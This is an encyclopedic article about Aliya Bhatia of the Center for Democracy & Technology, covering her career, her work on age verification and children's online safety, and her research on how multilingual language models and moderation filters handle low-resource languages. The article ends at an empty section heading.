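# Aliya Bhatia: career and work on multilingual AI and online speech

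## Education, earlier jobs and post at the Center for Democracy & Technology

Aliya Bhatia is a senior policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington, D.C. She works on access to online services for people who use languages other than English, and on children's safety online. Her best-known publication is "Lost in Translation", a 2023 report on how language models handle non-English text. She wrote it with Gabriel Nicholas, then a research fellow at CDT. She also contributed to a 2023 proposal to fund research in neglected languages and a 2025 study of how platforms moderate posts in Tamil.

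Much of this work concerns content moderation, in which people, software or both decide whether a platform removes, restricts, demotes or keeps what users post. The software may include a large language model, which learns to predict words by training on very large amounts of text and which developers can then adapt to many language tasks. A low-resource language is one with little good digital text for training and testing software, even if tens of millions of people speak it.

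### Education and first jobs

Bhatia has a BA in international relations and art history from the University of Toronto and a master's in public administration from Columbia University, according to *Aliya Bhatia*, a short biography from the Washington think tank New America. Her biographies give no year for either degree.

Before 2020 she worked at several research and policy groups, most of them in New York. New America lists Columbia's Entrepreneurship & Policy Initiative, the Brookings Institution, the civic-technology centre Civic Hall, the New York Immigration Coalition and Silicon Harlem, and says she worked on technology, civic participation, access and human rights. S.T.O.P., a New York anti-surveillance campaign group, adds the Digital Justice Lab and Canada's New Democratic Party. Neither source gives dates or job titles, so the order and length of these stints are unknown.

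According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Welcome Ellery and Aliya* (2020), Bhatia was a manager of the 2020 census campaign at the Association for a Better New York, a civic group. The census was the first in the US to run largely online, so households could go uncounted if they lacked a safe internet connection or believed a false rumour about the form. Bhatia coordinated partners in technology, government, civil society and the media, and drew up plans for dealing with disinformation, for digital security and for briefing journalists. In a staff profile in CDT's *How to Widen Researcher Access to Data and Protect Privacy* (2023), she says she worked with local government, libraries and the Census Bureau to give New Yorkers digitally secure places to fill in the form.

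Her biographies differ on how much of New York the census campaign covered. New America calls it "New York City-wide", and Bhatia writes on her website that she sat on the city-wide census taskforce. S.T.O.P. describes the work as covering New York State, with more than 150 partners and community organisations. The city seems more likely because it fits Bhatia's own account, though the campaign may well have had partners elsewhere. No published source resolves the difference.

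In September 2020 she joined Ranking Digital Rights as its communications officer. The organisation evaluates how the policies of large technology and telecommunications companies affect users' human rights, publishes an annual ranking of the companies, and presses them to be more open about what they do. According to Bhatia, it evaluates them against the UN Guiding Principles on Business & Human Rights, an international standard for companies' responsibilities to the people their business affects.

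Her job was to publicise this research on platform transparency, including the rankings, which other people produced. She set the strategy and messaging for the organisation's online channels, dealt with funders, journalists and allied groups, and took part in conferences. She joined at the same time as Ellery Roberts Biddle, the first editorial director, as part of a push for visibility.

### The Center for Democracy & Technology

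CDT was founded in 1994 and has a second office in Brussels. It describes itself as a nonpartisan organisation that advances civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age. It lobbies legislators, advises regulators, publishes research, files court briefs and talks with technology companies.

Bhatia belongs to the Center's Free Expression Project. The project's purpose is to promote law and policy that support users' free expression in the United States and abroad, according to *Emma Llansó*, the Family Online Safety Institute's profile of a director of the project. Much of that work is legislative advocacy and amicus briefs, which are arguments that outsiders to a case submit to a court. The project also defends intermediary liability protections, the rules that shield websites from legal responsibility for what their users post. The main American rule is Section 230.

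Two examples of CDT's work come from its annual report for 2022, *A Path Forward for Democracy* (2023). In the Supreme Court case *Gonzalez v. Google*, CDT and a group of technologists argued that a service cannot publish users' posts without also recommending some of them, so Section 230 should protect recommendations too. CDT also opposed a Texas law that requires large platforms to moderate in a "viewpoint neutral" way, arguing that it would deter them from acting against hate speech, disinformation and violent threats. CDT's defense of platforms' legal freedom to moderate is compatible with Bhatia's work on languages, which is mostly about how badly platforms can use that freedom.

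Bhatia's start date at CDT is uncertain. The earliest dated evidence is the newsletter of 31 January 2023, which introduces her as a policy analyst on the Free Expression Project, and she must have arrived after September 2020, when she started at Ranking Digital Rights. CDT's *Policy Counsel/Analyst, Free Expression Project*, a job advert from October 2021, describes an early-career post, with the "analyst" title for people whose advanced degree is not in law, but nothing connects that advert with her hiring. Nathalie Maréchal, a senior policy analyst at Ranking Digital Rights when Bhatia arrived there, also moved to CDT, becoming co-director of its privacy project in 2022.

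In the newsletter, Bhatia named two proudest moments at CDT. One was a comment her team submitted to the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Facebook and Instagram, about a drill music video that British police had asked Instagram to remove. The team argued for the free expression of Black drill artists and for a way for people to learn that police had bypassed legal channels to get lawful speech removed. The other was starting a new line of work at CDT on moderation and content analysis (using software to infer themes, tone or rule violations from existing text) in languages besides English. By the start of 2023, she was preparing a technical explainer with Nicholas for that spring. The same issue quotes her comment to *Foreign Policy* objecting to the "impunity and opacity" with which Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi used emergency powers to control online speech.

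The date of her promotion is also unclear. Her undated biography at Tech Policy Press lists her as a policy analyst, while her undated Lawfare biography lists her as a senior policy analyst. A copy of her profile on the social network Bluesky also has the senior title, above posts from November 2025, but this is at best a rough guide to the date. The latest dated piece under her name is an article of 5 March 2026. The only source for the months since then is her own website, which is undated and lists the senior post in the present tense.

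Bhatia also lists memberships in the Christchurch Call Advisory Network and the Trust & Safety Professional Association, a group for people who work in or study trust and safety. The network is a civil-society group that advises the governments and companies behind the Christchurch Call, a pledge against terrorist and violent extremist content that followed the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. She has written for publications including *Wired*, *Foreign Policy*, *Lawfare*, *The Wire* and *Indian Express*.

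Her reports for CDT present the organisation's views. They include research, sometimes a good deal of it, but CDT also campaigns on the same issues, so the recommendations are those of an advocate.

### Children's safety and age verification

The other half of her job concerns age verification, a popular cause about which she is sceptical. Age verification means checking a user's age, for example by identity document or face scan, before giving access to a service. Thirteen US states had approved laws restricting minors' access to social media by August 2025, according to Route Fifty's *How parents and teens feel about state efforts to regulate social media* (2025).

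CDT objects to age verification because it threatens privacy and access to speech. A service must check every user to identify children, so adults have to provide a document or a face scan to read things they have a right to read, and those who cannot or will not do so are shut out. CDT raised its privacy and First Amendment concerns in a 2024 brief to the Supreme Court, along with doubts about whether the tools work, as Benton Institute's *Using Internet Standards to Keep Kids Away from Adult Content Online* recounts. The Court nevertheless upheld a Texas law in 2025 that requires age checks on sexually explicit sites, a ruling that Public Knowledge's *Weighing in on the Age Verification Debate* describes as a break with precedent. How far that reasoning applies to ordinary social media is a separate question.

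The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a Senate bill first drafted in 2022, would give platforms a "duty of care" to prevent harm to minors. CDT argued that the duty was so vague that state attorneys general could use it against information for gay and transgender teenagers or about reproductive health care. It also objected that the bill treated parents' surveillance of teenagers as always good. CDT organized a letter to Congress from 100 human rights and LGBTQ+ groups and asked for a general privacy law instead. Bhatia lists a *Washington Post* article on the privacy debate over such bills and one in *The Verge* on a Senate committee vote among her selected writing and interviews.

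Her signed work on children's online safety is mostly with Michal Luria, a research fellow at CDT. In *The Kids Are Online*, Luria and Bhatia (2025) reported on a symposium about what policymakers can learn from research. In *Congress' Child Safety Bills Sound Good. Families Suggest They Won't Work*, Bhatia and Luria (2026) said a House committee was right to take up the needs of children and their families, but warned that its bills might not work and might not match what some parents want. Bhatia has also tied children's safety to moderation staffing. When TikTok planned to replace its German trust and safety team with AI, she told *The Guardian* that this would mean more mistakes and more harmful experiences, a comment CDT reprinted.

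The appeal to families draws on CDT research with 45 teenagers and parents. According to CADE's summary, *Center for Democracy & Technology study reveals gaps in child-safety policies*, age-verification mandates, strict screen-time controls and parental access tools often clashed with participants' privacy concerns and daily lives. AVPA (2025), the trade body for age-verification companies, replied that the sample was small and that participants had not heard about the safeguards now available. The industry has an obvious interest here, but both points are fair. A sample of 45 can identify objections but cannot establish how common they are, and some participants might have answered differently had they known about the safeguards.

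Six in ten adults want age verification on social media and gaming platforms, according to Common Sense Media research reported by Education Week (2026). Yet in Common Sense Media's *Adults Overwhelmingly Believe Children Need Age-Based Online Protections*, 86 percent were also concerned about the sale or sharing of children's age information, so many people evidently want the checks and share CDT's worry about them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Online Age Verification Makes Sense* argues that age limits can be in place sooner than redesigned platforms, but concedes that children will get around them on shared devices and accounts. KOSA's sponsors add that their bill does not require age checks. Joe Mullin, in a June 2026 post among Techdirt's *protect the kids* stories, accepted that the KOSA text says this but argued that the legal risk in the surrounding House package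 would push companies to check everyone anyway.

New York has worked out the details most fully. Its final rules of 28 July 2026 generally require a service that asks for government ID to offer another method too, which partly answers the objection about access. But Winecoff (2026), in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, points out that the rules set accuracy standards only for minors who pass as adults. The rules provide for measuring how often adults are mistaken for minors and let those adults appeal, but they don't limit the error rate. This gives companies a reason to prefer methods that turn adults away.

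Congress has not agreed on a law. The House passed its package on 29 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A Senate committee unanimously approved its own version of KOSA on 5 August, Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The Senate text would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors, according to MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026). This duty of care, which CDT criticized in 2022, also divides the two chambers, as Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) explained. There was still no consensus on 9 October, and Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) described hopes for a compromise after the midterm elections, perhaps with a minimum age for social media. Little time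 remains, because any bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 has to start again. Lenhart (2026) noted in November, in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, that the Democrat Hakeem Jeffries was expected to become Speaker of the House in the new Congress.

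## The 2023 report on language models and non-English text

In May 2023, CDT published the technical explainer that Bhatia had been preparing with Nicholas as a report. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) explains to policymakers how language models handle text in languages other than English, where they go wrong, and what companies and governments should do about it. Nicholas and Bhatia brought together computer-science research that they believed had hardly entered policy debate and illustrated it with examples, many of them invented. They ran no experiments of their own.

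The same authors published a companion essay, "The Dire Defect of 'Multilingual' AI Content Moderation", in *Wired* on 23 May. It is about how social media companies use these models to moderate posts, as CDT's research director, Thakur (2023), explained in *New CDT report + event tomorrow May 24, 2023 (10 am ET)*.

Nicholas and Bhatia focused on content analysis rather than chatbots, the main subject of public discussion in early 2023, because software that misreads what people write endangers free expression. Companies were already using multilingual models to analyze content. Meta claimed that its model XLM-R could detect harmful content in all 100 of its languages, Alphabet's Perspective API rated comments for "toxicity" in 18, and the dating app Bumble looked for abusive messages in at least 15. Many of the same weaknesses affect text generation, so the report is also a primer on the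 limits of chatbots.

### The resourcedness gap and how models get round it

A language model should rate "class" as far more likely than "clamoring" to complete the sentence "I was a bad student, I used to skip ____". Learning to predict words well takes a lot of text, and English has vastly more of it than any other language. Researchers use the term "resourcedness gap" for the difference between languages in the quantity, quality and variety of their text.

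The report describes how Google trained mBERT, a model for 104 languages, on 15.5 GB of English but as little as 10 MB of Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. The model therefore had about 1,500 times as much English as Yoruba to learn from. English accounted for 63.7 percent of websites, though only 16 percent of the world's population spoke it. Ten languages still make up 82 percent of internet content, according to *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* (Mukherjee and Mathew, 2026).

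Quality is a problem too. For many low-resource languages, web text has the wrong language label around 95 percent of the time. The clean text often comes from Wikipedia, parliamentary proceedings or the Bible, none of which resembles ordinary conversation. For a while, entering "dog" two dozen times in Google Translate and translating it from Maori produced a passage about Jesus' return at the end of days. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for better data, a problem the authors took up later in 2023.

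Developers can get around the shortage by training one multilingual language model on text in many languages, so that what it learns in one can help in another. The report gives the example of an Indian climate researcher who wants to collect Hindi tweets about the weather. One tweet reads "Main Agast mein shaal pahanta hoon" ("I put a shawl on in August"). To recognise that it is about the cold, the software has to connect "shaal" (shawl) with "thaand" (cold).

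A model trained only on Hindi may never have met the two words together. A multilingual model can make the connection through English:

1. It meets "thaand" near "cold".
2. It meets "shaal" near "shawl".
3. In its much larger stock of English, it meets "cold" near "shawl".

The model stores words as points on a kind of map, with words that appear in similar contexts close together. These three links place "thaand" and "shaal" near each other, even if no Hindi sentence in the training text contains both. Links between languages can come from pairs of translated sentences and from borrowed words, numbers and web addresses that appear in several languages.

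A developer can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task or language. In 2023, it was unclear why this worked as well as it did. Some researchers thought that models picked up rules common to all languages, while others thought they were just good imitators. Transfer was least reliable where a task depended on context. In some languages, models then did no better than random guessing at detecting hate speech.

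### Four claimed limits

Developers who lack text originally written in a language often use machine translation. They may translate English text into that language and train a model on the result, or translate everything into English and analyze it with an English model. Both methods can lose what a word means to the people who use it. "Dove" suggests peace in English, but the Basque word for it, "uso", can be an emasculating insult. A model that relies only on translated text might treat "uso" as peaceful even in a call for violence.

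Translated text also gets into training data by accident, because the web contains so much of it. Google Translate produced much of the Catalan on .cat websites, including official government ones. OpenAI relied on translation when it tested GPT-4 in 26 languages, using only questions translated from English, so the results gave little idea of how well the model would handle those languages as people write them.

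A model can translate a phrase correctly and still miss its local meaning. "Bangladeshi Muslim" is a neutral phrase in many languages, but in Assamese, spoken mainly in north-east India, it is a coded form of hate speech because it casts local Muslims as foreigners. A model that relies on Bengali because it has too little Assamese text would probably fail to flag the phrase. To recognise it, a model needs plenty of native Assamese text or help from someone who knows the politics of Assam.

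Multilingual models "do not and cannot work equally well in all languages", Nicholas and Bhatia write. The main reason they give is the "curse of multilinguality": a model has limited capacity, so the more languages it covers, the less it can capture what is particular to each. Developers have to choose which languages to prioritize, and they have a commercial incentive to neglect those whose speakers are poor or have little political power. Models tend to do somewhat better in languages that resemble a well-resourced one. When researchers tested mBERT on languages absent from its training data, it did better in Swiss German, which is close to German, than in Estonian, and worst in Uyghur.

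A model's fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments adds to the problem. A larger vocabulary makes the model more expensive to train, and developers usually choose the entries by how often they occur in the training text, which is mostly English. The vocabulary may therefore include "riposte" but leave out "escritorio", the ordinary Spanish word for a desk, or even whole letters of Tigrinya. These gaps make a filter easier to fool with typos or odd spacing.

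Errors in multilingual models can be hard to trace. Google researchers found that a version of Perspective flagged Italian tweets as hate speech if they contained "sfiga", which roughly means "bad luck". Only three training examples contained those letters, and two of them were labelled hate speech because they contained "sfigati", an insult meaning "losers". Nicholas and Bhatia then imagine a multilingual model carrying the mistake over to "şanssız", Turkish for "unlucky". Someone investigating the Turkish error would have no obvious reason to search the Italian data, and would need to know Italian to recognise the cause.

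Of the Basque, Assamese and Italian examples, only the Italian one describes a mistake that a model actually made. The Basque insult and the Assamese slur are real, but the failures to detect them are hypothetical. The Italian example also fits poorly with the claim that errors can't be traced, because Google's researchers traced it. The examples explain well how models could fail, but the claim that they do fail depends on the cited studies.

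### What the report recommended

Nicholas and Bhatia wanted companies to disclose where they use language models, in which languages, and what text they trained them on. They also wanted people to be able to appeal automated decisions to human reviewers who know the language. They criticised the race to cover more languages, in which Google followed Meta's 200-language model with a plan for one covering 1,000. They would rather companies hired local experts and showed how well a model works in each language.

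*Lost in Translation* argued that governments should never rely solely on language models for high-stakes decisions, such as a person's immigration status or access to social services. It also argued that the law should not require platforms to use automated moderation, either directly or through removal deadlines too short for any human team to meet. Software that cannot tell a slur from a journalist's report of a slur would remove a lot of lawful speech.

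The report recognises that if companies wait until their tools work properly in every language, English speakers will get the benefits first and the divide between them and speakers of other languages will grow. It calls this a "wicked problem" and leaves it to international bodies, companies and affected users to work out when the risks are worth taking.

### How the claims have held up

The models behind these claims are now outdated. Google released the original BERT in 2018, and GPT-4 came out two months before the report. Current models are much better in low-resource languages. An October 2025 version of *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, listed Yoruba scores for Anthropic's models at between 46.1 and 78.9 percent of their English scores. By mid-2026, Anthropic was reporting 87.0 to 98.5 percent for its recent models. The newer table uses the highest reasoning setting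 and leaves out up to 1.7 percent of questions, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the exclusions are too few to explain a rise of this size.

Translation has improved too. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation and grammar, the earliest models averaged about 0.33 on low-resource translation, while the best recent ones reached about 0.74. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that four leading models translated patient leaflets into Haitian Creole as faithfully as into better-resourced languages. Two years earlier, a study had found significantly more clinically serious errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese. The newer study used automated measures of meaning and tested formal documents, which are much easier to translate than slang.

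The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on the test. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Flash averaged 93.0 on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones, where the next-best model averaged 64.4. The drop is steeper in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), where the best model got 98.9 percent of answers right in the best-resourced languages, but all the models scored between 60 and 69 percent in the lowest-resourced group. Guessing would score 50 percent on that test.

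*HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages and found that performance fell short of English mainly in Swahili and Zulu. The models did about as well in Thai, which the researchers also counted as lower-resource, as in Japanese and Chinese, so a language's resource label is only a rough guide to performance.

Language models still "do not work equally well" across languages, and many languages barely feature in these tests. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but a 2025 study found that the major models it compared had meaningful coverage of only 42 and handled only four consistently, according to Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026).

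"Cannot" is harder to defend. The curse of multilinguality is real, but it is milder than the report suggests, and developers can buy their way out of much of it. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used some of these runs to fit a formula for a model's loss in a language, which measures how badly it predicts text:

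loss = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the size of the model, and D is the amount of training text in the given language. L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their results.

The middle term represents the curse. It grows with the number of languages, but φ is only 0.11, so going from 50 languages to 200 raises the term by about 16 percent, and a larger model reduces it. The last term represents the shortage of data. Here ψ is −0.04, which means that training on each language helps slightly with the others, so the model needs a little less text in each. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which takes about 3.8 times the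 computing power.

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found even less of a "curse of multilinguality". They trained 3-billion-parameter models on between 25 and 400 languages while holding the amount of English fixed. With the other languages in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers gave small languages extra weight, the loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, partly because of the noisy text this added, they believe. They caution that their models are far smaller than the leading ones.

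*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) found that performance declined as languages were added to models that read text as images, but that using a larger model more than made up for the decline. These models don't use the usual vocabulary of word fragments, so vocabulary cannot be the whole cause of the curse of multilinguality.

The original argument also had a gap, because limited capacity makes a model worse at its languages in general but does not by itself make it worse at Yoruba than at English. That difference depends on how much text each language has, and the ATLAS formula assumes an equal amount for all of them. In practice, developers run out of Swahili or Hindi text and have to reuse it, with diminishing returns. A bigger model can relieve a shortage of capacity but not a shortage of text, and the word "cannot" obscures that difference. Longpre and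 colleagues also found that languages help each other most when they share a script, which supports the report's warning about languages unlike any well-resourced one.

The performance of safety filters varies much more across languages than general language ability does. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 27 benchmarks for harmful content or unsafe answers. One of them, from Singapore, used the F1 score, which combines how much harmful content a filter catches with how often its warnings are right. The filter WildGuard scored 78.89 percent on Singlish, the local English-based creole, but only 2.32 percent on Tamil.

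WildGuard's developers had evaluated it only in English, so this result supports the report less than it seems to. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails fell from 66.50 percent on Singlish to 0.06 percent on Chinese, even though Chinese has plenty of data. Failures like these depend at least as much on whether a company built and tested its filter for a language as on how much text exists in that language.

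Software can also score higher in a language with fewer resources. In a hate-speech competition covering four languages, the best score was 0.85 in Bodo, which had the fewest resources, and 0.81 in English. The Bodo examples were easier, so these scores do not show that the software was better at Bodo. However, the people labelling the Bodo examples also agreed more often, and careful labelling can make up for some of the shortage of resources.

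The warning about machine translation still applies to moderation, despite the progress on formal documents. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath showed people Facebook posts in the original Mandarin and in automatic English translation, and the translation changed how harmful the posts seemed. Developers still rely heavily on machine translation. In PolyGuard, the largest multilingual collection of safety training data in Mustafa and Wu's review, 77 percent of the 1.91 million examples are machine translations from English. Some of the damage is avoidable, since another team cut the error rate in its Bengali translations from 71 to 12 percent by adding language-model rewriting and human correction.

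Later evidence most strongly supports the claim about local context. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks don't account for dialect or language mixing, although many of the affected users write this way. Researchers in Indonesia found that models that had seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* cites research that found hate-speech systems in Nigeria to be much less accurate than estimated on political posts in Pidgin or a mixture of languages.

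Filters can also block harmless text. One type blocks text that looks statistically unusual, on the assumption that attackers write strangely. In one test, it blocked 87.1 percent of harmless queries in Bengali and 97.9 percent of harmless queries that mixed languages.

More text would help with some of this, but probably not all. *Think Outside the Data*, based on interviews with 22 AI experts, concludes that the English-centred design of models would still cause trouble for languages that have complex word forms or are often mixed with other languages. Interviews cannot measure how much trouble, though the results from Indonesia also suggest that the design is a problem.

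There is less new evidence on whether errors are hard to trace. Researchers can now measure which languages help or hinder each other, and Longpre and colleagues estimated this for 1,444 pairs. But a moderator could not use the average effect of Italian on Turkish to explain why a model flagged a particular tweet. Errors may also have become harder to notice. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) put 50 questions to eight models and found their answers 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points less accurate in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English, although the writing stayed fluent. The study is small, but readers could easily miss such errors. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure how often a system wrongly flags or refuses harmless text, which was the mistake in the "sfiga" case.

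## The proposal to pay for research in neglected languages

Four months after publishing *Lost in Translation*, Nicholas and Bhatia published a commentary in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (2023). It argues that outside funders should pay to close the resourcedness gap, because companies and academics both have reasons to leave the work to someone else.

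### Why companies and academics hold back

Companies get most of their training text by scraping the web, which is cheap but yields little good text in low-resource languages. A company that wants better text has to find, commission or scan it. To test a model, it also has to hire and train native speakers to label examples.

Nicholas and Bhatia describe web text as a public good in the economist's sense, because one company's use of it leaves just as much for the others and no company can stop its competitors from using it. A company that paid to put good Tigrinya text online would bear the whole cost, while its rivals could train on the text for free. This free-rider problem gives each company a reason to wait for another to pay.

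This explanation is weaker for text that a company commissions, because the company can keep that text to itself. The main obstacle is then low returns. The commentary also notes that a language may have hundreds of millions of speakers and still be a poor investment if most of them live in poor countries. Companies that free-ride on each other could agree to share the cost, but an unprofitable language needs a subsidy.

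Academics who work on low-resource languages must first create the data they need, and then struggle to get attention or funding for their research. Those who work on English have plenty of data, established tests and prestigious conferences, and each published result makes the next project easier.

To show the imbalance, Nicholas and Bhatia used a count of 5,290 papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, between May 2022 and January 2023. In their abstracts, 4,720 papers named no language, 311 named English and 27 named German, the runner-up. On those figures alone, English leads German by less than 12 to 1. But papers that name no language are almost always about English, as the linguist Emily Bender had pointed out in 2019. Counting all of them as English gives a much larger ratio:

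(4,720 + 311) / 27 ≈ 186

The commentary is sensibly cautious in saying that there were "likely 100 times" as many papers about English. The ratio would still reach 100 if barely half of the unnamed papers were about English. It is much more sensitive to the German figure, and would fall below 100 if just 24 of the 4,720, or about one in 200, were about German. The commentary calls the papers published, but the web address it cites is for a dashboard of submissions. The count may therefore include rejected papers, though it would still be a fair guide to what researchers were working on.

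### Local groups, competitions and the LORELEI precedent

Nicholas and Bhatia wanted governments, foundations and technology companies' research-grant programmes to fund existing groups of local researchers. Their examples include Masakhane, a grassroots community that works on African languages, and similar groups for Arabic, Indonesian languages and the Indigenous languages of the Americas. Such groups often know what their languages lack, but don't have the money to provide it.

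In *Beyond English-Centric AI*, Bhatia's CDT colleagues Radiya-Dixit and Bogen (2024) described how these groups work. Masakhane's members vote on its agenda, and people who join as translators can later help build models. AI4Bharat, a university lab in India, recorded 16,237 speakers of 22 languages and paid them according to the daily wage in their district. After a trial in a rural area, it changed a role-play about hailing a cab to one about arranging transport for cattle or grain. This work takes time and money, and Radiya-Dixit and Bogen acknowledge that a platform facing hate speech during a violent conflict may have to act sooner.

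The commentary also proposed competitions modeled on EVALITA, an event hosted by Italy's computational-linguistics association. Researchers submit datasets for a task, such as identifying misogyny in Italian, and others compete to train the best model. The best results appear in the conference proceedings, so researchers get a publication. Companies get test data, some of which Google has used to evaluate and improve its Italian moderation.

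EVALITA is the commentary's best evidence that academic work of this kind can reach a platform. But Italy already had a professional association to run the event and enough researchers to enter it, and many languages lack that support. HausaNLP, a group for Hausa and other African languages, offers some encouragement, because the AI company Cohere used a dataset from one of HausaNLP's competitions to build a multilingual model, though not specifically for moderation.

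Nicholas and Bhatia also wanted funding for social science. Researchers would study who suffers from poor moderation in a given language and weigh the benefits of more capable models, such as stopping scams, against harms such as lost jobs.

The nearest precedent was LORELEI, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2015 to 2020. It was meant to build translation and information-extraction software for American humanitarian missions in places where people speak low-resource languages. DARPA gave the $26 million to large American universities and defense contractors, and none of it directly to researchers from the language communities.

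LORELEI produced many good datasets that still improve models today. Nicholas and Bhatia object that it favored software that could adapt quickly to any new language from a small amount of text. This preference for breadth has since become standard in the industry, and they argue that it suits basic translation better than moderation. The preference made sense for DARPA, which could not know where the next emergency would be. Their commentary gives no evidence that local groups would have achieved more with the same money, and it calls the proposed investments "modest" without giving a figure.

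### Whether data is the main problem

The most detailed criticism of this approach came from researchers connected to Bhatia. In *Think Outside the Data*, published in October 2025, Farhana Shahid, Mona Elswah and Aditya Vashistha argue that blaming poor moderation on scarce data overlooks how companies label posts and how they train and use models. They thank Bhatia and Nicholas for their support, and Elswah worked at CDT.

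Their interviews include examples of problems that more text would not fix. One company assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand. A Tamil researcher said that gig workers, who are usually men, would rate a comment like "you are my sweetheart" as harmless, while women who had received such comments recognised them as part of a pattern of harassment.

The criticism is only partly fair to the 2023 commentary, which also lists commercial incentives, colonial history and the models' English bias as causes, and proposes that local experts run the projects. But the commentary treats labelling mainly as an expense, does not discuss who decides what counts as hateful, and gives little attention to how to get platforms to use what researchers build.

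The proposal's biggest omission is access to platforms' own data. Nicholas and Bhatia mention in a footnote that companies could train on users' non-public posts, but set the idea aside because of the legal and privacy problems. Shahid and colleagues treat researchers' lack of access to posts as central. A Tanzanian professor told them that in Kenya's 2007–08 election people had spread hatred with the word "madoadoa" ("spots"), but by 2022 they were using phrases from a popular song. Researchers could not study the change because they had neither the old posts nor the new ones. A grant to Masakhane would not reverse Meta's closure of CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts, or TikTok's decision to limit its research access to the US and Europe.

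The interviews can't establish how much scarce data matters compared with other factors, but a 2025 test of 517 African languages on 16 tasks supports the emphasis on data. Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* reports that the researchers attributed the gap with English to policies that had left some languages short of data, not to the languages' complexity.

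Despite the criticism, Shahid and colleagues recommend much the same funding as the 2023 commentary, from the same kinds of funders, and also name Masakhane. They also recommend legal rights of access to platform data, like those in the EU's Digital Services Act, and cheaper computing power, because Swahili researchers could not buy the necessary chips in Kenya or Tanzania. Many of the interviewees could benefit from such funding, since most were academics or ran start-ups.

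### Open data and community control

Some interviewees described companies behaving much as the free-rider argument predicts. Start-ups and moderation vendors said large technology companies often wanted their tools and datasets only for free. A linguist who works on Quechua, an Indigenous language of South America, said Google had proposed an unpaid collaboration. If a foundation pays for a dataset and publishes it, the same companies get it for free. The 2023 commentary presents this as an acceptable trade-off for better moderation, but the people who supplied the data may disagree.

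Bhatia's article in The Wire, *Government Agencies Should be Careful in Allowing Free Access to Western AI*, gave more weight to their interests. It is undated but probably appeared in autumn 2024, since it describes CDT's October 2024 brief as new. Her website lists it under a different title, which warns against giving technology companies "A Blank Cheque of Access". She meant access to India and its billion potential users in general, not only to language data.

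Bhatia cited Free Basics as a warning. This Facebook programme offered Indians cheap internet access, but only to Facebook and a handful of other Western services, and India's telecoms regulator banned it in 2016. She wanted the government to consult the public before welcoming AI companies, and to make sure their investment supported local language groups. She also wanted companies to consider paying local experts and to work with groups that could obtain speakers' consent. Her example of consent was Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation that has recorded and digitised Māori but keeps the right to decide who may use the recordings to train AI.

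Open data conflicts with community control. Te Hiku's control depends on being able to refuse a company, which it could not do under an open licence. If every community kept its data as Te Hiku does, the data would no longer be a public good, and communities could charge for it. But a company that sees little profit in a language might decline to pay, leaving its speakers with worse software.

Compromises are possible. NusaCrowd, an Indonesian project, let contributors keep control of their datasets and offered them co-authorship, although its scoring system still favored publicly available data. A community could also publish test questions but charge for training text, so outsiders could check a model without getting the whole collection.

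Language datasets carry risks that licenses don't address. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the researcher Chenai Chair warned that they could help states and companies monitor what people say, sometimes in countries with weak data-protection laws. She also feared that favoring some languages over others would worsen political tensions.

Bhatia had raised a similar concern about governments in an interview with Coda Story, probably in mid-2023. The interview was about "sovereign AI", models that a country develops itself to avoid depending on foreign companies. She said that existing models carry over assumptions from American English, which is one reason a country might want its own. But she also warned that India's push to give Hindi national status was harming its regional languages.

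Bhatia returned to the subject in 2025, in a newsletter by Eileen Guo of *MIT Technology Review*, reposted by the blog infotechzy as *Why World Is Looking to Ditch US AI* (2025). She wanted to limit the government's role because a government could decide which languages to advance or which views to include in the training data. The 2023 commentary, which invited governments to pay, does not resolve this problem. Giving the money to local groups would help, but a government would still choose the groups.

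### Funding in 2025 and 2026

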